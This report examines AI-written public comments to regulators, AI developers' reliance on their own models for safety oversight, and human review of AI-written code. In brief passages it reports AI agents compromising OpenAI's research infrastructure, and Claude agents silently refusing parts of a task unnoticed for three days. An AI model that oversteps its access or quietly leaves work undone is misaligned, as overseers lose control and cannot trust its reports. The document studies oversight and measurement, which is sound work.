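In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's Attorney General and four district attorneys to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). An astroturf campaign is an organised campaign disguised as a spontaneous one. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote her article that month. The district was considering checking the letters more aggressively and setting up a secure website for comments.

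The officials also wanted an investigation of a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the air district planned to phase out gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 letters against the plan came from a software company that uses AI. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Ten people whose names were on letters told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not sent them. The council denies using AI to send the letters, according to *Σκάνδαλο με επιστολές AI για τους θερμοσίφωνες αερίου* (iEnergeia.gr, 2026), an article on a Greek energy website.

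Eighty-five letters are few enough for any agency to read, so any harm in the Bay Area came from deceiving officials about what residents thought, not from overloading them. District staff recommended delaying the rule by a year, but this does not prove that the letters persuaded them. In November 2026, the Sierra Club's *A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again* (2026) announced that the club's supporters had helped defend the standards.

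Two county commissioners in North Carolina accidentally discovered false emails supporting a gas pipeline when they replied and the supposed senders knew nothing about them. CiviClick had also worked on the pipeline campaign.

California's legislature responded with SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. It passed the Assembly by 74 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may comment on state regulations, speak at public meetings or request public records. It also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency. People may still use AI to write their own comments, as long as they don't submit far more than a person ordinarily would.

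The law's ban covers only false representation by means of AI, so it might not have applied to the South Coast letters if Clevinger is right that AI did not write them. A campaign that put real people's names on letters without permission might still break other laws.

Agencies will also struggle to tell which comments AI wrote. The law lets them use detection tools that AI companies must provide under an earlier statute. But according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, those tools detect AI-generated audio, images and video, so they don't help with letters. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill partly for this reason. They feared that officials would question commenters about their identity, or wrongly dismiss a real person as a bot. They also pointed out that fraudulent bulk letters are possible without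 AI.

### What share of comments AI writes

Two small studies of particular consultations had very different results. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* covers two proceedings at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, one on the move from old telephone networks to internet technology and the other on satellites. The institute ran all 144 comments through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classified 131 (91%) as fully human and two as fully AI-generated, and found some sign of AI in the other 11.

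One of those 11 came from a satellite company, Embratel. Pangram also scores overlapping passages of a document separately, and it gave low scores to the company's arguments about foreign ownership and financial guarantees. Its scores rose above 50% for many of the more routine passages, including a list of proposals for reporting satellite positions. The institute's interpretation is that lawyers wrote the substance and used AI for the formulaic parts. (The institute's own article is entirely the work of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, as the institute discloses at the top.)

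Most comments in these proceedings came from companies, trade associations and advocacy groups, and neither proceeding attracted a mass campaign. The institute expects AI-written comments to be more common where campaigns use volume to imitate public support.

In *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes (Student Financial Aid)*, Lambert (2026) examined comments that the US Department of Education received in 2025 on changes to student aid. A detector flagged 215 of 707 comments, or 30%, as probably written by AI. Lambert is the director of marketing and sales at Originality.ai, which sells the detector, and she ends by recommending it to regulators. That doesn't make her figure wrong, but she gives no error rate for the detector, so it is difficult to know how many of the comments AI wrote.

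She also excluded 417 of the original 1,124 comments because they had fewer than 100 words. The flagged share falls to 19% if people wrote all of these short comments, and rises to 56% if AI wrote them all. The true share seems closer to 19%, since the flagged comments were longer on average than the others (250 words against 185), but the study's data cannot confirm this.

Lambert warns that AI-written comments were concentrated on the most important topics, citing the 84% of flagged comments that mentioned eligibility for aid. This conclusion does not follow from her data, because she does not report what share of the unflagged comments mentioned it. If that share was also 84%, there was no concentration. Longer comments are also more likely to contain any given keyword, whoever wrote them.

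The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. A telecoms lawyer and a student worried about a loan have different reasons to use a chatbot, and the studies used different detectors. Neither follows comments over time, so neither can show that the share of AI-written comments is growing.

### Correcting for detector error

Detectors make two kinds of mistake. They miss some AI-written comments, and they flag some that people wrote. Let p be the true share of AI-written comments, d the detection rate (the share of AI-written comments that the detector flags) and f the false-positive rate (the share of human-written comments that it flags). The share of all comments that it flags is then

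flagged share = p × d + (1 − p) × f.

Solving this equation for p gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written comments and flags 30% of all comments. With a false-positive rate of 2%, the true share of AI-written comments is 0.28 / 0.88, or about 32%. With a false-positive rate of 10%, it is 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%.

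| Comments flagged | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 90% | 10% | 25% |
| 30% | 50% | 2% | 58% |
| 3% | 90% | 2% | 1% |

The Education Department figure is fairly robust to false positives, which could account for all of it only if the detector wrongly flagged 30% of human writing. As the third row shows, the figure could also be too low if the detector misses many chatbot-drafted comments that people later edited.

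False positives distort low figures much more than high ones. If 3% of comments are flagged and the false-positive rate is 2%, most of the flags are mistakes. In the FCC proceedings, a detector with that rate would wrongly flag about three of the 144 comments if people had written them all. Pangram classified two as fully AI-generated. Its false-positive rate may be much lower than 2%, but unless it is, two flags are not evidence of AI use.

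Researchers could easily measure false positives by running the same detector on comments the same agency received before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. People wrote nearly all of those comments, so almost every flag would be a mistake. Neither study reports doing this.

The same errors make it risky to use detectors to reject comments. Some agencies were considering systems to screen out AI-generated comments in June 2026, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Suppose AI wrote 50 of 1,000 comments, and an agency's detector catches 90% of AI-written comments but wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones. It would flag 45 of the AI-written comments and 95 of the 950 human-written ones. If the agency rejected every flagged comment, about two-thirds of the rejected comments would be human-written.

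### Fake comments before chatbots

The largest known case of fake comments did not involve chatbots. In 2017 the FCC consulted the public on repealing net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, and received about 22 million comments. New York's Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for more than eight million, and one college student on the opposite side used simple software to submit more than seven million under invented names.

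This makes it hard to treat false names as evidence about AI. Even if a thorough investigation found that 60% of the South Coast letters were fake, the share would be smaller than in the FCC's 2017 consultation, five years before ChatGPT. That consultation was an extreme case, however, and a fair baseline would come from a random sample of ordinary consultations held before chatbots.

AI could make fake comments more varied. The makers of fake comments in 2017 relied heavily on repeated text and templates, which software can group. A chatbot can give each invented person a different argument and style at almost no cost. If campaigns are switching to AI, agencies should find fewer near-identical comments in each campaign. Agencies that already group duplicates could track this from their existing records, without deciding whether AI wrote any particular comment.

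### Whether AI help widens access

Some AI-written comments are beneficial. Companies can pay lawyers to follow every proposed rule, while most people have never read one. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could narrow this gap. Participants wrote mock comments on a proposed policy, some with a model's help and some without, and reviewers rated the comments.

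Participants with AI help found the task easier, whatever their level of education, and reviewers rated their comments higher. The benefit was no larger for less educated participants, so AI did not close the gap between them and everyone else. But Arsenault and Kreps suggest that an equal improvement could still matter more to people who start further behind. For example, if officials took seriously only comments that scored at least five out of ten, two extra points would help a comment that would otherwise score four, but not one that would already score seven.

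AI help did not make participants feel that they understood the policy any better. This is a problem for officials who treat a well-written comment as a sign that its author knows the subject. If anyone can produce such a comment with AI, officials will have to judge the argument itself, which takes longer. The experiment used mock comments, so it cannot show whether an agency would have acted on any of them.

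Objector, a British service, illustrates how the same tool can improve access and add to officials' work. It uses AI to scan planning applications for possible grounds for objection, then drafts letters and speeches. The couple who designed it estimate that they had spent hundreds of hours trying to navigate the planning system to oppose a development near their home. Each objection it drafts may come from a real neighbour with a real complaint, but the planning office still has to read them all. Even with a perfect detector, counting AI-written comments would not distinguish these objections from fraudulent ones.

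### Better measures

The simplest improvement would be for agencies to record how many hours their staff spend on comments as well as how many comments they receive, because the number of comments alone is a poor guide to the workload. If software sorts 20,000 letters into 20 templates and each template takes 15 minutes to read, the work takes five hours. If all 20,000 letters are different and staff spend two minutes on each, it takes 667 hours, or about four months for one full-time employee.

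Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote SB 1159, worries most about small towns. In a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, he imagines a town of fewer than 10,000 people where officials have 48 hours to process 30,000 automated comments, with three or four from real residents mixed in. At two minutes per comment, that would take about 21 people working around the clock. His example is hypothetical, and the accounts of the South Coast case include no figures for staff time.

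Hours per comment can fall because staff have better software, including AI that sorts comments, or because they have stopped reading carefully. An agency would therefore also need to measure how well staff read the comments.

The share of comments with false identities would measure deception directly, whether or not AI was involved. An agency could draw a random sample of names and ask each person whether they had sent or approved the comment. This is difficult by email. At the response rate in the South Coast check, the district would have had to contact almost 14,000 people to get 400 replies, enough for a margin of error of about five percentage points. Even then, those who replied might not have been typical. Phone calls or letters to a smaller sample, with repeated attempts to reach people, would be more reliable than mass emails. The agency should also contact people who commented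 independently of any campaign, to find out how many genuine commenters forget that they commented or fail to reply.

An agency has a legal duty to consider the significant issues that comments raise, so the most useful measure would be how many of those issues it missed. After a rule is final, independent reviewers could take a random sample of comments, list the substantive points and check whether the agency addressed each one. Staff hours and counts of false identities would not show whether the agency still did its job.

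Reviewers will miss points too, but two of them working separately can estimate how many. Suppose one finds 40 points, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 24 of the first one's 40 points, or 60%. If that is also the share of all points that the second reviewer found, there are about 50 in total (30 / 0.6). Together the two found 46, so they missed about four. The estimate will be too low if some points are so obscure that both reviewers tend to overlook them.

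If agencies began to miss more of the points raised in comments, that would be evidence that they are falling behind. It would suggest that AI was the cause only if the increase was concentrated in consultations with many AI-written comments. Federal agencies already publish most comments and their replies to them, so reviewers could use consultations from before 2022 as a baseline.

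## AI developers' reliance on their own models for safety work

Companies that build AI use their own models to run safety experiments, grade the results and check other models' work. This may well strengthen oversight, but it is unclear whether people could still do the job without the models.

Use is how much of the work a model does, whereas dependence is what people could no longer do or check without it. A safety team that has a model summarise every test result uses it heavily, but hardly depends on it if its members could read the results themselves in an extra afternoon. Another team may depend on a model it uses only once a month, because it has no other way to search millions of lines of logs for signs of sabotage.

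Nearly all the published figures measure use rather than dependence. They still matter, because people can't become dependent on a tool they don't use, and one or two also give some hints about dependence.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research its Claude models do. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

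The first of these, the R&D Automation Index, uses a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where a task involves no AI, to AL5, where AI does the whole task without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads". According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

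凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes how Anthropic used Claude to measure its own reliance on Claude. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then researched how staff carried out these tasks and how much of the work AI did, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI involvement. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

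Random mistakes by the rating model are unlikely to explain the rise. If it often misclassified lower-level work as AL4, it should have rated more than 1% of the February work AL4 too. A bias that grew over the same months is harder to rule out. The model rates work from written records, which capture what agents do in detail but not what researchers think through on their own, so it may overstate AI's contribution as agents become more common. Anthropic could check this by asking people to rate a few hundred of the tasks.

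The index can also exaggerate change because it classifies tasks as above or below a threshold. If much of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have pushed a quarter of it over the threshold by August. A 26-fold rise in the work Claude leads therefore does not mean Claude contributes 26 times as much.

The index also does not distinguish between supervisors who could have done a task alone in a day and those who could not have done it at all. A task is at AL4 if either kind of person supervises it.

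### Safety's share of the computing

Anthropic reports that about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, the only period the figures cover. Safety's share was about 12% of the computing power used for what Anthropic classes as AI-driven research.

If AI-driven computing is a subset of all research computing, these two percentages imply that safety computing is twice as AI-driven as research computing overall. Suppose AI-driven research takes 20 of every 100 units of research computing. Safety work gets 6 of the 100 units, of which 2.4 (12% of 20) are AI-driven. So 40% of safety computing is AI-driven, compared with 20% of all research computing. The 20 units are hypothetical, but the ratio is the same for any number up to 50.

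That is the closest thing to a published sign that safety research relies on AI more than other research does, but it could have an innocent explanation. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing that has little to do with agents. Safety teams do less of this training, so their computing would look more AI-driven even if they used agents no more than anyone else.

The 6% figure also doesn't measure how much Anthropic cares about safety. Anthropic calls the estimates conservative and points out that some safety research needs human expertise more than computing power. A team of 50 people who read transcripts all day would barely raise the figure. If the team had Claude do the reading instead, safety's share of computing would rise, and the team might become more dependent on Claude.

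### OpenAI's research figures

*Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published eleven days before Anthropic's account, claims that OpenAI has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to release a system.

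By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the ratio measures running time, so 3.1 means 24.8 hours of agent activity, spread over many agents working at once, for each eight-hour human day. Hours spent on a failed experiment count the same as hours that lead to a discovery.

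OpenAI also measured how often agents succeed. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This suggests that people were still needed and knew enough to step in. But an intervention could be anything from catching a serious error to changing one's mind about a chart's colour, and it is unclear how carefully anyone checked the successes that involved no intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. This may underrepresent safety research, where it is often hard to tell whether a result is right.

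OpenAI's account also includes a smaller detail that comes closer to showing dependence. Several teams used to hold office hours where colleagues could get help with experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that those posts moved to.

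The researchers presumably asked agents instead and got faster answers. The team that ended its sessions now spends the time improving other systems, which is sensible. But a fallback can disappear this way without anyone deciding to remove it. If OpenAI had to switch off its agents tomorrow, researchers would immediately need people to answer their questions again, and the team would have to restart the sessions.

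### AI doing safety research

The best-known test of automated safety research is an experiment from April 2026, which Anthropic describes in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety and let them work on it without step-by-step guidance. The score was the share of the performance gap between a weak model and a strong one that a method recovers:

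share recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (strong model's score − weak model's score).

In problems of this type, a weak model usually supervises the training of a stronger one, standing in for people who must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. If the weak model scores 60 and the strong one 80, a method that reaches 70 has recovered half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents recovered 97%. In the invented example, those results would be scores of 64.6 for the people and 79.4 for the agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the nine agents worked a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

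The comparison exaggerates the agents' advantage. Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, a tenth of what the agents had, and other researchers might have done better or worse. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. According to a summary by the firm Winsome Marketing, the agents' findings did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. That is a serious limitation, because the purpose of safety research is to make those larger models safe.

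The problem also suited agents because it came with a score, so they could try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever raised it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is concerned with whether a model is secretly working against its makers, and nobody has a comparable score for that. The agents' success is therefore a poor guide to how well they would answer that question.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the two researchers depended on Claude. They made some progress without the agents, so the problem was not beyond their abilities. Testing for dependence would require checking whether they could understand the agents' methods well enough to spot a mistake.

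Agents can also leave safety staff with a false idea of what work has been done. Anthropic disclosed a case, reported by the investment platform Webull, in which Claude agents refused parts of a task. Nobody noticed until a person reviewed the work three days later. People had therefore kept at least one check that did not rely on agents, but anyone who used the results during those three days would have been relying on work that the agents had not done.

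### Models as graders and reviewers

Developers also use models to read the results of safety tests. A test may produce tens of thousands of transcripts, and a second model, the grader, reads each one and flags any in which the model under test lied, cheated or broke a rule. Researchers then see the percentage flagged and perhaps a few examples. Chan and colleagues, whose GovAI paper supplied the definition of oversight, describe how AI already helps to analyse results, for instance by identifying patterns across experiments.

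A team depends more on its AI grader when the behaviour it is looking for is rare. Suppose a test produces 20,000 transcripts, and the staff could read 500 of them if the grader were unavailable. If the model misbehaves in 5% of transcripts, a random sample of 500 would give an estimate within about two percentage points, so the team would lose little without the grader. If the model misbehaves in one transcript in a thousand, there is a 61% chance (0.999 to the power of 500) that the sample would contain no examples, in which case the team would probably conclude that the behaviour doesn't occur.

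Safety staff often care most about rare behaviour, because something a model does one time in a thousand will happen many times a day when millions of people use it. They may already have no substitute for AI graders in finding such behaviour. This reliance doesn't necessarily mean oversight has declined, because before AI graders existed, nobody read 20,000 transcripts and rare problems went unseen.

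The greater danger is that the grader may miss the same kinds of errors as the model it grades. People can measure how often the grader misses common errors by reading a few hundred randomly chosen transcripts, including ones the grader passed. They cannot do this for rare errors, because they would have to read far more transcripts than they have time for, which is also why they need the grader.

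Researchers seldom disclose that they relied on a model to check something. Thomas Kwa of METR did so in a note on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, warning readers that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the code was as good as before and some standard economic assumptions hold. He also warned that colleagues disagreed with him.

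Claude is made by the company he was studying. There is no reason to think Claude skewed the algebra, and a person could check the note in an afternoon, so he used the model without depending on it. This one example shows that outside evaluators can share the habits of the developers they evaluate, but it would take a survey to find out how common the practice is.

### What GovAI's metrics could reveal

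Eight of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose could reveal developers' dependence on AI. The other six measure how well AI performs on research tasks, how badly models behave in tests, how often AI tries to subvert real research, how efficiently developers use computing power, how they divide it, and what share of their spending goes on it. Publishing these six would not reveal what a developer's staff could do without AI.

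| Metric | What it could show about dependence | Closest figures from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI alone, people alone and the two together | What people can do without AI | Anthropic's April experiment, on one problem with two people |
| Detection of deliberate sabotage in a test environment | How much detection relies on AI monitors, if staff repeat the test without them | METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring |
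| Staff surveys | How much AI helps with oversight tasks | Anthropic's staff survey and Slack polls, both about research in general |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Which decisions rest on AI advice | OpenAI's statement that people make them |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people still check work themselves | OpenAI's breakdown of what agents do, not people |
| Defects in AI output, by level of review | What gets through when only AI checks | OpenAI's intervention rates, a distant relative |
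| Number and seniority of researchers | How many people could take over | None in the September figures |
| Actions AI may take without approval | Where no person is involved | None in OpenAI's account |

The most useful comparison is between people working alone and people working with AI, because the people-only group shows what people could still do without AI. Chan and colleagues consider such experiments only moderately feasible, because skilled participants are expensive and the rules for working with AI have to be standardised.

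The sabotage test could measure dependence directly if staff ran it once with their AI monitors and once without, then compared how many attempts they caught. METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, so outside access for this kind of work is possible.

OpenAI sorts the text its agents produce by type of work and finds that high-level planning remains a very small part of it. This fits the claim that people still decide what to do, but an agent can shape a decision with one short recommendation, which a word count would hardly register. The breakdown is close to what is needed, but it would be more informative to ask the people who made a decision whether they had looked at the evidence themselves.

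### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

Staff surveys are cheap, which makes them tempting as a measure of reliance. METR's reviews of Anthropic are a good reason for caution.

In May 2026 METR examined part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research. Some of the evidence came from a survey of how staff used the model. METR concluded that the survey revealed little about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Another reason was that METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

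According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see. The original argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

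A survey about dependence would have the same weaknesses, and respondents might also misjudge their own dependence. Someone who has used Claude every day for a year may have a sincere belief about whether they could manage without it, but they have had no recent chance to test that belief.

Informal polls from October 2026 show how inaccurate such answers can be. Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Taken literally, that rating means they would lose 92% of their output without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

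Estimates of how much AI raises staff productivity can affect safety decisions even when few people believe them. Anthropic had estimated that AI progress would double only if staff productivity rose roughly ten times more than it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* replied that this implied a speed-up of labour of about 40-fold, when fivefold would probably be enough. An error of that size would make a dangerous threshold look far away when it was close.

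METR's second assessment, published on 5 November 2026, used far better data. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to training data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty.

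These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the pace would fall if AI were withdrawn. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, so the pace without AI would be 1.2, a fall of 40%. If the new pace is actually 1.3, the fall would be 18%, and if it is 3, the fall would be 53%. All three estimates are far below the 92% that the polls imply.

Even 40% measures use more than dependence, because the calculation assumes that staff could simply go back to working as they did in 2025. If they had lost the habit or the skill, or if nobody understood the AI-written code, the pace might fall below its 2025 level, at least for a while, which would be a clear sign of dependence. The estimate also covers progress in capabilities, and safety work could be affected more or less.

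METR's interviews support the view that people were still directing the work. Staff told METR that they used models mainly as assistants and that the models contributed little fully autonomously, although there were signs that this would change soon. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR as finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

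### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it was and was not allowed to discuss. The analysis of possible bottlenecks was also removed, as thezvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That analysis might have shown which steps still needed people, which would have helped in judging dependence.

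McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. This is a reasonable argument for hiding what drives the speed-up, but a weaker one for withholding figures on oversight, because knowing how many test results Anthropic's staff can read unaided would not help a competitor train a better model.

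The November work also revealed a gap between what Anthropic believed and what it published. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

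Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a warning threshold if AI plausibly caused it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded from the public text that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Cotra is a METR researcher, but she did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

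None of this proves that Anthropic misled anyone, since the estimate was below two, if only just. But it is a reason to be careful with figures that a developer chooses, calculates and rounds by itself, including the automation index. Outside evaluators have some of the same ties. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it uses their models for free in its own research and engineering.

### OpenAI's restrictions as a natural experiment

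A developer's sudden loss of access to a model is a natural experiment in how much it depends on that model. Something close to this happened at OpenAI in 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The amount of computing used for this type of training fell sharply while teams reorganised their work.

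On 7 August, early evidence suggested that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks, and the company restricted it to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in these training workloads fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

The other models must already have had about three times as much computing as Astra for a 17.2% rise to offset that much. The total therefore fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that researchers find another use for computing that a restriction frees up.

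In this episode, OpenAI's research continued after one model became harder to use, and researchers switched to other models within a week. Staff would probably do the same in a study that withdrew a single model, so researchers may measure very little dependence even if the staff would be helpless without any AI.

The Astra restrictions provide much less evidence about safety work. They limited the training of models and where Astra could run, but researchers kept their coding agents and by mid-August were using more than three agent-workdays per human workday. OpenAI's measurements of where computing went don't show how many errors its staff caught or how well they understood their results. Most of the Astra computing between 20 July and 6 August went to tests of safety and security improvements, so the normal balance between safety and other research had also changed. There was no comparison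 group, because the restrictions began during an emergency that affected everyone.

A similar episode would be more useful if the developer recorded how long its safety staff took to review a standard set of results before, during and after the restriction, and how many problems they found each time.

### A withdrawal test

A developer could test its safety staff's dependence on AI before an emergency by briefly taking AI away from some of them and measuring what they can still do.

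The test would use real safety tasks with known answers. Staff might read transcripts from a safety test in which colleagues had planted cases of cheating, or review an AI-written experiment with a deliberate flaw. The company would randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then record how many planted problems each group found and how long they took. Random assignment matters because people who volunteer to work without AI are probably those who need it least.

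The result depends on how much AI a developer withdraws and for how long. Removing only the company's newest model tests whether staff can switch to another one, as OpenAI's staff did, while removing all AI tests whether they can do the work themselves. A one-day test would exaggerate dependence, since anyone is slow on the first day without a familiar tool. Two weeks would give people time to adjust, but would disrupt a developer's work far more while it is racing its competitors.

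One test shows how much a team would lose today, but a second is needed to show whether that is getting worse. The size of the loss alone can mislead. Suppose staff look for 100 planted problems, then repeat the exercise a year later with new problems of equal difficulty.

| Test | Found with AI | Found without AI | Lost on withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Second year, if AI improves | 95 | 50 | 45 |
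| Second year, if people decline | 80 | 35 | 45 |

The loss grows from 30 to 45 in both second-year cases. In one, people find as much without AI as they did before, and AI has added to what the team can find. In the other, the team finds no more with AI than before and less without it. The developer can distinguish these cases by looking at the results with and without AI, but not from the loss alone. A fall in the unaided result might come from lost skill, new staff or work that has become harder to follow, so the developer would also have to compare teams that use AI heavily with teams that hardly use it.

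The test can only include problems that somebody thought to plant, and this weakness is difficult to fix. If AI-written research goes wrong in ways nobody expects, staff could do well on the test and still miss the problems that matter.

### Whether reliance adds to capacity

OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, and this argument has considerable merit. If an AI grader reads 20,000 transcripts where people used to read 500, overseers know more than they did before. It would be strange to call that a loss of capacity because they could not do it by hand, just as it would be strange to say telescopes weakened astronomy because astronomers cannot work without them.

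The argument holds if safety benefits from automation at least as much as the research it has to keep up with. Chan and colleagues suspect it may not, because progress in safety is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. OpenAI similarly concedes that it cannot assume safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. If safety does fall behind, capacity could grow every year while the oversight gap still widens.

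A safety team that relies on a model may also have to decide whether that model is dangerous, a problem astronomers don't have with their telescopes. If the team suspects that the model is deceiving its makers, it can't trust the model to grade the evidence, so it would have to investigate without its best tool when the stakes are highest.

A developer can prepare for this by keeping a model it trusts more, either an older one or one from another company. OpenAI's researchers found other models to work on within a week in August, so switching is at least practical. It may not help if the two models share blind spots, as they might if the developer trained one partly on the other's output. Developers could measure the overlap by planting problems, having each model look for them and counting how many both miss.

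## How much AI-written code and agent activity people review

Programmers usually read each other's code before using it, and their tools record who commented on what. These records began before AI agents wrote much code, so they provide a baseline that most of the AI developers' own figures lack.

### Pull requests and code review

A programmer who wants to change shared code normally edits a separate copy, then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared version. In code review, a colleague reads the proposal, may comment on particular lines, and either asks for corrections or approves it. If a merged change causes trouble, someone can revert (undo) it with another pull request.

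Review catches mistakes and forces at least one person besides the author to understand the change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which proposes examining developers' staff on their own work, cites 2014 research by McIntosh and colleagues, who found that participation in reviews predicted how many defects software had after release.

The records are much better evidence that a review happened than of how careful it was. A reviewer who reads 500 lines closely and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who clicks "approve" without looking. Comments are better evidence of attention, but reviewers have less to comment on when the code is good, so a fall in comments can mean either better code or less careful reading.

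### Open-source AI projects

The largest set of figures comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield. The paper analyses public AI projects belonging to 224 organisations on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It compares a baseline of the first quarter of 2024, when its methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

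Among 337 regular contributors who were active in every quarter of the study, the median amount of code submitted rose by 183%, from about 6,300 lines in the baseline quarter to 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026.

Bodkin and colleagues detected AI by looking for traces such as a note that Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) had generated a change, or an author account belonging to an agent. They found traces in 17% of pull requests by the end. The true share must be higher, because some tools leave no trace by default and some ways of merging code erase traces. Many of the changes in the "no AI detected" group were therefore probably written with AI.

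Bodkin and colleagues put 42 accounts in a separate group because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. They defined the group by volume alone and did not check how much of its code AI wrote, though these accounts presumably use a lot of automation.

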